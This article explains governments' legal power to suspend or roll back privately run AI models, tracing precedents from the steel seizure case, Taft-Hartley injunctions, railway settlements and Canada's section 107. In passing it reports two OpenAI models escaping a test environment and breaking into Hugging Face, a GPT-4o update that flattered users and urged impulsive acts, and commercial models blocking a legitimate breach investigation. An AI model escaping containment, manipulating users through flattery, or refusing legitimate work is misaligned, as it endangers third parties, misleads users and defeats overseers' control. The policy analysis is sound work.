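# Government power to suspend or roll back privately operated AI systems in national emergencies

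## What it means to suspend or roll back an AI model

Emergency power over AI models is a government's legal authority to make a company withdraw a model it operates, or restore an earlier version, faster than ordinary law would allow. The United States used such a power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that global access to Fable 5 had returned.

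Politicians and journalists use "kill switch" to mean both the government's power to suspend or roll back a model and the technical ability to turn one off. Technical kill switches have long been used in other industries. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. The plant's owner installs the system, and a sensor triggers it. With a legal kill switch, a public official triggers the shutdown instead, but depends on the company having built a way to carry it out.

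### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one of the model's processing units acts on another, and training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

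Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, therefore mostly keep the weights file to themselves and run the model in data centres they own or rent. A model run this way is called a hosted model. When someone types a question into an app, the app sends it to the data centre, where chips run it through the weights and only the answer is sent back. Programmers send requests the same way through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call on another's.

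The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes between an AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, and an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Anyone drafting an order has to know which of the two it targets, since a company can often remove a tool or tighten a filter without changing the model's weights.

Developers often distribute their models through other companies. Customers can use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Anthropic's own API or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to the research firm Sacra. This can put a working copy of a model outside the developer's direct control. According to *Data protection*, part of AWS's Bedrock documentation, Amazon copies each provider's software into accounts that Amazon's staff operate and the provider cannot enter. A developer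 presumably needs Amazon to act to withdraw a model from those accounts, so an order addressed only to the developer may not be enough.

Suspending a model also affects businesses that build products on it and those businesses' customers. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offers models from several developers. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot on 12 June, the day Anthropic suspended it, but kept the other Claude models running. Copilot customers lost access to Fable 5 even though they had no contract with Anthropic for that service.

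### Suspension, rollback and shutdown

A suspension is an order or act that makes a model temporarily unavailable to some or all users. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is an example. A suspension does not delete the model's weights, and unless the order forbids it, the developer can keep running the model internally to find and fix the fault.

A rollback replaces a model in use with an earlier version, or removes a capability added since. OpenAI carried one out on its own initiative in April 2025. On Friday 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, late on Sunday, which quickly removed much of the harm.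 On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the old version and that version was acceptable. Rollback is therefore a natural remedy for a bad update, but a poor one for a danger present since the model's first release, because there may be no safe earlier version that can do the same work.

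A shutdown stops a model from running both inside and outside the company, with no set date for its return. Companies do something close to this when they retire old models. GitHub (2026) announced in July that on 1 September it would remove five models from Copilot entirely, and a sixth for everyone except individual subscribers on annual plans. It suggested a replacement for each. This is only a partial example, because a model removed from one product may still run in others.

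Suspending public access to a model differs from shutting it down, because the developer can still run it internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI was still testing one of the two internally, the news agency Anadolu reported. Suspending public access would not have affected that model, because the public did not have access to it yet.

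### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it mainly by refusing requests. It doesn't have to recover anything from users, because they never held the weights. The host can also act in smaller steps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists limiting the rate of use, revoking a customer's access, updating safeguards, and discontinuing the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things to that copy.

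An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so its developer cannot recall the copies others have made. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the file and reposted it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update but not the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

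Deleting the public copies of an open-weight model still does some good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts removal from the big hosting platforms as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones. Fixing flaws is also harder with open weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for all its users at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people install it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can undo the release.

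A government might also want to preserve some uses of models that their developers cannot shut off. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July break-in with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the developers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. An order to Z.ai would therefore not have stopped that copy.

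How much a suspension achieves depends partly on what people can download instead. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software organisation Mozilla, argues in the opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that because such capabilities are spreading, switching off one company's model yields "friction and time" but little safety. The argument is strongest for capabilities that open models already have. If the hosted model can do something that no public model can, suspending it may give people the few months they need to repair vulnerable systems.

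Some models fall between the two types. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* observes that when a customer runs a closed model on its own premises or on a device, stopping it requires remote access to the machine and a shutdown mechanism that the user has not disabled. A hosted model remains easy to withdraw only while its weights stay secret. If they are stolen, the thief's copy is as hard to withdraw as a published one.

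### How an emergency power works

An emergency power is authority to act faster, or with fewer procedural steps, than ordinary law allows. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) gives the usual justification, which is that existing law may not fit an unexpected crisis and a two-chamber legislature cannot always deliberate and respond in time. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, adds that even a quick change in the law might damage principles that people value in ordinary times. A temporary grant of power avoids rewriting the permanent rules under pressure.

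The process typically has four steps. First, a legislature defines the event that will trigger the power. An official later finds that the event has occurred. The official then issues an order, which is binding immediately. Finally, the issuing agency or a court reviews the order while it is in force.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, follows this pattern. The secretary of homeland security would determine whether a "covered incident" had occurred and issue the order. According to Anadolu, such incidents include unintended AI conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not lift the restrictions.

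Triggers vary in how much they limit officials' discretion. That bill specifies events and amounts, while the National Emergencies Act of 1976 leaves the decision to declare an emergency largely to the president. By Goitein's count, a declaration unlocks powers in 137 statutory provisions. Under the definition above, a law can also grant an emergency power without requiring a declared emergency. An example is an export-control law that lets officials bind a company by letter, without the usual rulemaking.

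The power is fast because review comes after the order takes effect, but that is also the source of most of the danger. In ordinary regulation, the people affected usually get to argue their case before a rule binds them. Here, a mistaken order does damage before anyone reviews it. Whether the speed justifies that risk depends on whether it is worse, in the case at hand, to leave a dangerous model running for another month or to shut down a harmless one for a month. The legislature has to guess the answer before it has seen the case.

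### Stop orders, seizures and product recalls

A stop order is a government order to stop a private activity. It leaves the business's owners and managers in place, and their staff carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would work this way. According to Anadolu, the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers, and the company would have to carry out the order and confirm that it had done so.

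In a seizure, the government takes possession or control of the business. The Brennan Center lists taking over domestic communications among the powers that an emergency declaration can give a president. Applied to AI, a seizure might mean officials running a developer's data centres or taking custody of its weights. The government could then keep the model in service for its own purposes, which a stop order does not permit. A seizure and a stop order may cost the developer's shareholders the same while they last, but they raise different legal questions about the authority an official needs and about compensation.

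A rollback order is only loosely a stop order, because it requires a company to stop running one version of a system and run an earlier one instead. Orders under the bill could require a developer to move dependent services to a backup system or an older version of the technology. With such an order, the government begins to choose what the company offers, though it does not take possession.

The word "recall" also causes confusion. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but an ordinary product recall concerns goods that buyers already have. A car maker that finds a faulty brake, for example, often settles the terms with a regulator and asks owners to bring the car in for repair. Users of a hosted model have nothing to return, because the company never gave them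 a copy. Withdrawing an open-weight model would require a true recall, but it would fail because users can copy the model and, unlike drivers with bad brakes, may have little reason to cooperate.

### What any such power must settle

Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A statute has to settle these questions first. The decision could belong to a president, a department head, a technical agency or a judge, and each choice balances speed against expertise and independence differently.

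Deciding what evidence should justify an order is harder than deciding which official should issue it. The developer holds the logs and understands the model, while the government may hold intelligence that it will not share, so either side can be confident without having all the facts. Krikorian asks for a published threshold, a technical finding and a way to contest the scope of an order. Each of these takes time, and emergency powers are meant to let the government act quickly.

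A statute must also specify what an official may order, from disabling a single capability to a full shutdown, whether milder measures must come first, and how long the order lasts. If nobody has to renew or end a suspension, it can become a permanent shutdown without anyone deciding that it should. Duration also affects judicial review, because a court that takes months to rule offers little protection against a three-week order.

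A suspension costs the developer revenue from the first hour, and businesses that built on the model lose whatever they were using it for. Many of those businesses may be outside the country that gave the order. The June suspension cut off users in the United Kingdom without warning, according to Mondaq.

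## The steel seizure case and the need for a statute

A president who orders a company to take an AI model offline needs legal authority for the order, however real the danger. The leading American case on the source of such authority is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power. Most of the Court's reasoning also applies to an order suspending an AI system, although Truman wanted to keep the mills running rather than shut them down.

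### The seizure of the mills

The steelworkers' contracts were due to expire at the end of 1951, and their union gave notice of a strike. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union stayed at work in the meantime. In March 1952 the board proposed a settlement, which the union accepted but the companies did not. Truman thought the price increase the companies wanted would wreck his controls on inflation. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

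A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize and operate most of the mills. Daily operations changed little. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States, and the companies could still pay dividends, but Sawyer could now set wages and working conditions. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and later wrote that Congress could reject it, but Congress took no action.

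Truman had other procedures available. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him seek a court order delaying a strike for up to 80 days. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed him to place a compulsory order for defence goods and seize the plant if the producer failed to fill it. He could also condemn property through the courts under the Defense Production Act of 1950, but the government's lawyers called that process too cumbersome for the crisis. Justice Tom Clark pointed out that they gave no reason for not using the Selective Service Act. He found that in September 1918 the government had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania manufacturer and seized its plant the same day.

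The companies sued. A district judge ruled for them on 30 April, an appeals court put that ruling on hold the same day, and the Supreme Court decided the case on 2 June by six votes to three. The workers then went on strike for 53 days and settled on roughly the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

### Black's rule and Jackson's three categories

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorised the seizure, and Black found no authority for it in the Constitution. He held that command of the armed forces does not include the power to take private property to stop labour disputes from interrupting production. The president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not authorise the seizure either, because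 that duty is to carry out laws made by Congress. Black observed that Truman's order read like a statute, since it gave reasons for a policy, laid down rules and empowered an official to write more of them. Only Congress could enact such a policy, whatever earlier presidents had done.

Later courts have relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that a president's power varies with what Congress has done. He distinguished three situations:

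- Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president has all his own power plus whatever Congress can delegate. Courts presume that the act is valid, and if they do strike it down, it is usually because the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has only his own constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may have authority too. Jackson expected the outcome to depend more on events than on legal theory.
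- Congress has opposed the act, expressly or by implication. The president has only what is left of his constitutional power after subtracting Congress's. A court can uphold the act only by holding that Congress has no say over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. He wrote that Congress had already addressed the seizure of private property in three statutes and that Truman had followed none of them.

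### The argument from necessity

The government's lawyer told the district court that its case rested on inherent power, meaning power that comes with the presidency and needs no statute, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In the Supreme Court, the government argued that the Constitution, by vesting "the executive Power" in a president, had granted every executive power a government can have. Jackson asked why the framers had then bothered to list minor powers such as requiring written opinions from department heads. He added that they knew about emergencies, yet the only measure they expressly provided for one was suspending habeas corpus (the right to challenge a detention in court) during rebellion or invasion. He suspected that they feared "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". His main example was Weimar Germany, where governments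 suspended individual rights on more than 250 occasions in 13 years before Hitler had them suspended permanently.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by two colleagues. The secretary of defense had sworn that a stoppage would immediately cut the production of weapons, and that the army was holding the line in Korea with ammunition instead of soldiers' lives. The companies did not contest this. Vinson argued that Congress had ordered Truman to carry out two programmes, one to arm the country and one to control prices. A strike would defeat the first, and giving the companies the price increases they wanted would defeat the second. Truman seized the mills to preserve both programmes until Congress could decide, much as a court preserves the status quo while it hears a case. Vinson mocked the majority for what he called a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, and he cited a long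 line of presidents who had acted before Congress did. Lincoln, for example, seized the railway and telegraph lines into Washington without a statute, and Congress later confirmed the power.

Justice William Douglas accepted that the emergency was grave but said this didn't settle which branch of government should deal with it. I think the timing also counts against Vinson's argument.

Truman told Congress that he saw no need for it to act at once, and Congress then had almost eight weeks to pass a law. A president facing an attack within hours would have a stronger argument from necessity than Truman did.

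The ruling did not settle whether a president ever has inherent emergency power. Clark, who voted against Truman, thought a president has extensive authority in a grave emergency unless Congress has laid down a procedure for handling it. Counting the dissenters, four of the nine justices held some version of that view. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president might do about an imminent invasion or attack. Justice Felix Frankfurter left open whether a president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it.

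### Wartime seizures and the Iran hostage case

Most earlier seizures rested on a statute. Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorised the executive to seize factories, transport, communications or storage, always with limits. Some powers expired after a fixed period, and others applied only after an owner had refused to meet the government's needs. President Wilson carried out eleven industrial seizures around the First World War and claimed statutory authority for all of them. Franklin Roosevelt made twelve before June 1943, when Congress passed a general seizure law for labour disputes. Existing statutes covered three of those, and six more came after Congress had declared war. The other three, all between June and December 1941, resembled Truman's.

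One of the three was an aircraft plant in California, and Jackson himself had defended its seizure as attorney general. Vinson quoted that defense against him. Jackson replied that the cases differed, since the aircraft company had government contracts, held government-owned machinery and had nearly consented. In any case, he wrote, he would not let his past advocacy bind him as a judge.

Frankfurter accepted that a long, unbroken practice, known to Congress and never questioned, could show what "executive Power" means. Three seizures in six months fell well short of that standard. The argument from long practice succeeded in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), a Supreme Court case that arose from the Iran hostage crisis. Dames & Moore, an American company, was suing Iran for about $3.4 million over work on a planned nuclear plant, and a court had frozen property of Iranian banks to secure the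 claim. To free the hostages, President Carter agreed to lift such freezes and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Reagan then suspended the lawsuits.

The Court upheld both steps, but on different grounds. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president control foreign-owned property in a declared emergency, gave him express power to "nullify" and "transfer" interests in it, which covered the freezes. No statute authorised him to suspend lawsuits, but the Court inferred that Congress approved. Presidents had long settled citizens' claims against foreign governments, with at least ten settlements since 1952, and Congress had set up a commission to distribute the money and repeatedly amended the law to fit new settlements. The Court also described Jackson's categories as points along a spectrum and stressed that its decision was narrow.

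### An order with no statute behind it

Suppose a president orders a developer to suspend a frontier model and cites only the Constitution. Under Black's reasoning, the order fails because telling a private company what it may run is lawmaking. That would be true even if the company kept possession of its servers, but Douglas's separate argument would then be weaker. He argued that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because a seizure requires compensation and only Congress can provide the money.

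Under Jackson's approach, the order would fall in the zone of twilight if Congress had left the matter open. The government's case would be strongest if a foreign state were using the model to attack American power stations at that moment. That is close to the attack Burton had in mind, and Jackson would have given the president wide latitude to use force against outside enemies. The case would be much weaker if officials only expected the model to become dangerous in a few months, because Congress would have time to legislate. A president also could not rely on the argument from *Dames & Moore*, because there is no long practice of presidents switching off AI models. Such a practice could develop if presidents repeatedly issued these orders and Congress kept funding and adjusting the programme around them.

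A president might also order a suspension of a few weeks that lapses unless Congress approves it, as in Frankfurter's example. Frankfurter declined to say whether that would be lawful. A court might never rule on the question, because the suspension could end first. The steel companies waited 22 days for their first injunction and 55 for the final decision, while the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days.

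### An order under a statute written for something else

A president will usually prefer to cite a statute. If its words cover the order, the president is in Jackson's strongest position, and it doesn't matter much that Congress wasn't thinking about AI when it passed the law. Courts have sometimes read such statutes broadly. When Roosevelt's government seized Montgomery Ward, a department store and mail-order company, in 1944, an appeals court upheld the seizure under a 1943 law, even though that law covered plants, mines and facilities equipped for manufacturing, production or mining.

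That was in wartime, and the current Court has been stricter. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it held that IEEPA, the statute from the Iran case, did not let the president impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must settle significant matters of policy, and wrote that emergency statutes are no exception. Only two other justices joined that reasoning, Reason (2026) reported. Three more agreed with Roberts that the text of the statute did not support the tariffs, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). A developer fighting a shutdown could therefore cite a majority for reading emergency statutes closely, but not for the major questions doctrine. The government would probably answer that suspending one company's model is a much smaller matter than taxing imports from whole countries.

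A president can be in a weaker legal position when a statute authorises a similar action than when there is no statute at all. Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case about a law that let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. The president's instructions led an officer to seize a ship coming from a French port. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might have had the power to order this if Congress had said nothing, but that Congress had excluded it by authorising only the other kind of seizure. By the same logic, a law that lets officials restrict foreigners' access to a technology could count against an order that cuts off Americans too. The government would reply by citing *Dames & Moore*, in which related statutes helped the president. But in that case the Court also relied on decades of practice and saw no sign that Congress objected.

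### When Congress has considered a shutdown power and not enacted it

Members of Congress have already proposed shutdown powers for AI. If Congress declined to grant them and a president ordered a shutdown anyway, the developer would argue that Congress had refused the power and that the order belonged in the category where Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

The steel case supports that argument. In 1947 the House voted down, by more than three to one, an amendment that would have let the president seize strike-bound industries. Frankfurter treated this as equivalent to a written prohibition. He reasoned that Congress hardly ever writes into a law what the president may not do, so a court that waited for such words would ignore a deliberate choice. Also, if courts gave failed bills no weight, a president who lost the vote could issue the same policy as an order.

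Morrison (2013), in *The Sounds of Silence*, argues that courts should draw no conclusion from congressional inaction, whether it helps the president or hurts him. His constitutional argument starts from *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which he argued for the winning side. The Court held that a vote by one house of Congress cannot change anyone's legal rights, because a law must pass both houses and be presented to the president. Morrison reasons that if a vote by one house has no legal effect, a failure to vote has none either. He also points out that Congress may fail to act for many reasons, some consistent with agreement and others with disagreement.

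Vinson's dissent contains an example of this. When Congress debated a plant-seizure amendment in 1941, some members opposed it because they believed the president already had the power. The amendment failed, and a court that read its failure as a refusal to grant the power would have attributed to those members the opposite of what they believed.

Morrison's position helps a president less than it might seem. He agrees that Truman should have lost, on the simpler ground that if Truman needed authorisation from Congress, he didn't have it. Ignoring a failed AI bill would only leave the president with the same authority as before the bill was introduced.

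Under existing case law, the significance of a failed bill probably depends on how it failed. A bill that dies in committee is weak evidence of Congress's will. A recorded vote against a shutdown power is stronger evidence, especially if Congress passes a different scheme instead, as it did in 1947 when it chose mediation and temporary injunctions over seizure. Justices Burton and Clark both relied mainly on the procedures Congress had enacted. So if Congress passes a shutdown law with its own triggers and time limits, a president who bypasses them will be in much the same position as Truman.

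## Government intervention in strikes and lockouts

The 80-day injunction procedure in the Taft-Hartley Act, which Truman declined to use against the steelworkers in 1952, is still law. Presidents have used it dozens of times. It also covers lockouts, in which an employer shuts its workers out to pressure them.

### The Taft-Hartley procedure

The U.S. Code's *National emergencies; appointment of board of inquiry by President* (2023) and the provisions that follow it set out the first three steps below. The rest come from the U.S. Code's *Injunctions during national emergency; adjustment efforts by parties during injunction period*.

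1. The president forms the opinion that an actual or threatened strike or lockout affects all or a substantial part of an industry, and that it will "imperil the national health or safety".
2. The president appoints a board of inquiry, which can summon witnesses and documents. It reports the facts and each side's position, but it may not recommend a settlement. The president must publish the report.
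3. The president may then direct the attorney general to ask a federal district court for an injunction, meaning an order forbidding the strike or lockout. The court must find for itself that the dispute is broad enough and dangerous enough. Higher courts can review its order.
4. While the injunction lasts, the two sides must make every effort to settle, with help from federal mediators, though neither has to accept a mediator's proposal. After 60 days the board reports again, and this report includes the employer's last offer.
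5. Within the next 15 days the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, holds a secret ballot of the employees on that offer. It then has five days to certify the result.
6. The attorney general must ask the court to lift the injunction, and the court must agree, whichever way the vote went. The president sends Congress a full report, with any recommendations.

The 80-day figure is the sum of the 60, 15 and 5 days in these provisions, which don't state the total. A settlement ends the injunction sooner. If the employees reject the offer, they can strike again, and a president who still sees a danger has to ask Congress for a new law.

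### How the Supreme Court read "health or safety"

A strike that began on 15 July 1959 shut about 85% of the country's steel mills. President Eisenhower waited 86 days before appointing a board of inquiry. The board reported ten days later that it could not name any important issue on which the two sides agreed. The government went to court the next day, 20 October, and won an injunction against the strike on 21 October. But an appeals court put the injunction on hold while the union challenged it, and the strike continued until the Supreme Court ruled for the government on 7 November.

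In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United Steelworkers of America v. United States* (1959), the union argued that "national health" meant people's physical health, while the government argued that it included the health of the economy. The district judge had accepted the government's reading, citing the millions of workers whose jobs depended on steel. The justices left the question open and held that the strike endangered national safety because it was delaying particular defence projects. Some missile programmes, for example, needed kinds of steel that no working mill made, and the navy could not get boilers and compressors for its ships.

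Justice Douglas, the only dissenter, argued that Congress had deliberately excluded economic harm. The House bill had covered threats to the public "health, safety, or interest", but the Senate's version, which became law, did not include "interest". Douglas quoted John F. Kennedy, then a congressman, who had told the House that "interest" could cover anything and that he would not want the power used in a car workers' strike. Douglas read "national health" as concerning heating homes, delivering milk and protecting hospitals.

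An AI statute that used Taft-Hartley's wording would have the same uncertainty. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids it by specifying an amount of economic damage, although someone would still have to estimate the damage during the incident.

The union also argued that the injunction was far too broad, since only about 1% of steel went to defence and reopening a few mills would have been enough. The Court replied that the statute did not require the government to plan a partial reopening or to prove that one was impossible. Justices Frankfurter and Harlan, who joined the ruling and explained their views a month later, added that judges were unqualified to redesign an industry. They pointed to a sworn statement by Eisenhower's chief economic adviser that the defence orders alone would need 25 to 30 rolling mills and their supporting furnaces. Justice Douglas asked what authority there was to send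 500,000 people back to work if 5,000 or 10,000 could make the steel.

The practical reason is weaker for a hosted AI model, because a developer can often disable part of the service and leave the rest running, although Anthropic found in June that this isn't always possible. A court could still cite the steel case for refusing to consider a narrower order, so a legislature that wants narrow orders should require them in the statute.

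The ruling also limited judges to deciding whether the facts meet the statutory test. They do not weigh the government's other options or the injunction's effect on bargaining. Frankfurter and Harlan wrote that the president's opinion did not bind the court but deserved weight, and that judges should not question whether cabinet-rank officials were competent to give the opinions they had sworn to. Douglas thought this came close to making judges a "rubber stamp" for the president. Judges have not always deferred, however. In March 1978 a judge ordered striking coal miners back to work for a few days, then declined to extend the order after most of them ignored it.

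### How presidents have used the procedure

Presidents have intervened under Taft-Hartley 37 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley's National Emergency Provisions* (2023). Not every intervention led to a request for an injunction. LeRoy and Johnson, in *Death by Lethal Injunction*, counted 32 disputes up to 2001 in which a president sought an injunction. In about half of the 37 cases, the two sides worked out their differences, according to Transport Topics' *Why Biden Says He Won't Invoke Taft-Hartley in Port Strike*.

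Half is a respectable rate for a law that cannot impose terms, but some of those disputes would have ended anyway, and the settlements may have favoured employers. LeRoy and Johnson argue that the injunctions badly hurt strong unions in steel, shipping and the docks, which nearly always lost the strike and then lost ground in bargaining. They also link the long decline in American strikes to President Carter's action against the miners in 1978. Their figures give that claim only modest support. Large strikes fell from 298 in 1977 to 219 in 1978, but there had been only 231 in 1976. The evidence from individual disputes is more persuasive, because an injunction takes away the union's main source of pressure and gives the employer 80 days to prepare for the next walkout.

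The procedure had gone unused for more than 20 years when employers at 29 Pacific ports locked out their dockworkers in autumn 2002. On 7 October President George W. Bush appointed a board of inquiry, citing damage to trade and possible delays to military supplies. The board reported the next day, and that evening a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the ports to reopen. The judge later extended the order to the full 80 days. Work resumed on 9 October, and the two sides reached a six-year agreement in late November, well before the injunction was due to expire.

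This is the Taft-Hartley case most similar to an order to suspend or roll back an AI system, because the government was telling companies, rather than workers, what to do with their own facilities. It also shows how fast the procedure can move, since the judge issued the order about a day after the board was appointed.

Presidents have sometimes decided not to intervene. President Clinton let a strike at the delivery company UPS run for 15 days in 1997, saying that the law required "severe damage to the country" before he could intervene, according to the Congressional Research Service. LeRoy and Johnson believe he held back only because the public sided with the strikers, which would mean that the statutory test restrained him less than public opinion did.

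### Railways and the settlement of 2022

Railways and airlines come under the Railway Labor Act of 1926 instead of Taft-Hartley. The older law delays a strike for longer. The two sides must go through federal mediation, which has no fixed time limit. If mediation fails and either side refuses arbitration, a 30-day wait begins. The president can then appoint an emergency board, which has 30 days to report, and neither side may act for another 30 days after that. Unlike a Taft-Hartley board, this board usually recommends settlement terms.

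When the waiting periods run out, Congress often steps in. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, published in November 2022, reports that Congress had done so 18 times, usually after the emergency board had finished. It sometimes extended the waiting period and sometimes sent the dispute to binding arbitration.

In 2022, President Biden's emergency board recommended pay rises of 24% over five years for railway workers, and the railways and unions reached tentative agreements based on its report. Members of eight unions accepted the agreements, but members of four rejected them, largely because they provided so little paid sick leave. Congress imposed the agreements on all twelve unions, and Biden signed the resolution on 2 December, a week before a strike could have begun. The House also passed a measure adding seven days of sick leave, but it fell short of the 60 votes it needed in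 the Senate.

Congress has never legislated to end a dispute under Taft-Hartley's emergency provisions. The Congressional Research Service thinks it probably could, because in *Wilson v. New* (1917) the Supreme Court upheld a law that set railway workers' hours and pay to avert a national strike. The rail cases show that a legislature can settle the dispute behind an emergency as well as delay a stoppage. Congress could do this quickly in 2022 because a board had already written the terms, but four unions had to accept a contract that their members had voted down.

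### Canada's section 107 and the Air Canada strike

In Canada, the federal labour minister can start the process of ending a strike without a court. Section 107 of the Canada Labour Code, added in 1984, lets the minister direct a tribunal, the Canada Industrial Relations Board, to do whatever the minister thinks necessary to settle a dispute. Ministers rarely used it before 2024. By 2026 they had used it 10 times in two years, according to the Western Standard's *Labour minister defends Ottawa's repeated strike interventions*. Doorey (2025), a labour law professor at York University, objects that the government's reading of the section lets one politician override the right to strike by emailing the board.

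About 10,000 Air Canada flight attendants walked out on Saturday 16 August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the minister, Patty Hajdu, intervened less than 12 hours later. NetNewsLedger quoted her calling the strike a threat to public welfare because Air Canada carried over 40% of pharmaceuticals and organ tissue. *Statement from Minister Hajdu* (Hajdu, 2025) also cited supply chains and an uncertain economy. At her direction, the board ordered the attendants back to work by 2 p.m. on Sunday and sent the dispute to binding arbitration.

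The union refused. Air Canada dropped its plan to resume flights that day, when the strike was already affecting about 130,000 travellers daily (Gillies, 2025). On Monday the board declared the strike unlawful, but the union kept striking (JURIST, *Canada labor board declares Air Canada flight attendants strike illegal*, 2025), and its president said he would risk jail. The two sides then reached a deal overnight after nine hours of mediation (Mondaq, *Lessons From The Air Canada Strike's Dramatic End*). They agreed to a process for binding arbitration, and the arbitrator later upheld the core wage terms, according to the airline's lawyers (Fasken, *Air Canada secures favourable arbitration outcome in national flight attendant wage dispute*, 2026).

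The order did not get planes flying by its deadline. It may have pushed both sides towards a deal, but the union's defiance probably did too, and the sequence of events does not show how much each contributed.

The order also had little independent scrutiny before it took effect. The board has held that it must follow the minister's directions. In a 2025 ruling on an earlier order against postal workers, it found that section 107 does not violate the Charter, Canada's bill of rights, and that it had no authority to review the minister's decision. Castanet's *CIRB rules against Canada Post union's challenge to back-to-work order* reported that one of the board's three members dissented. The board must therefore issue the order without examining the reasons for it, which is close to the role Douglas feared American judges would take on.

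Canada's Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to strike in 2015. On 6 February 2026, ruling on two cases, the Ontario Court of Appeal held that back-to-work laws breach this right but that governments can justify them, according to Hicks Morley's *Back to work legislation justified under section 1 of the Charter* (2026). One case, which arose from a 2018 postal strike, depended partly on whether the law gave workers fair and neutral arbitration in exchange for the strike, according to HRD's *Ontario court establishes new constitutional framework for back-to-work legislation* (2026). Both cases concerned laws that a legislature had debated and passed, so they do not settle whether a minister may order strikers back to work by direction. Unions' challenges to the section 107 orders, including the one at Air Canada, were still before the courts in September 2026, according to CityNews'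 *Labour bill will test limits of Ottawa's power to quash strikes* (2026).

The government has tried to clarify the power with Bill C-39, which would explicitly let the minister have a business resume operations or send a dispute to binding arbitration. The minister would first have to consider a special mediator's report and find that the stoppage harms the "national interest". Hajdu calls this a high bar. Adam King, who teaches labour studies at the University of Manitoba, told the Canadian Press that the bill was "Section 107 on steroids". A committee added a parliamentary study and debate after each use of the power, according to Head Topics' *Labour Congress says Bill C-39 amendments fail to protect right to strike*. *Liberal MPs pass contentious Bill C-39, legislation set to go to Senate* (Ha, 2026) reports that the House of Commons passed the bill on 3 December 2026 and that it now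 goes to the Senate.

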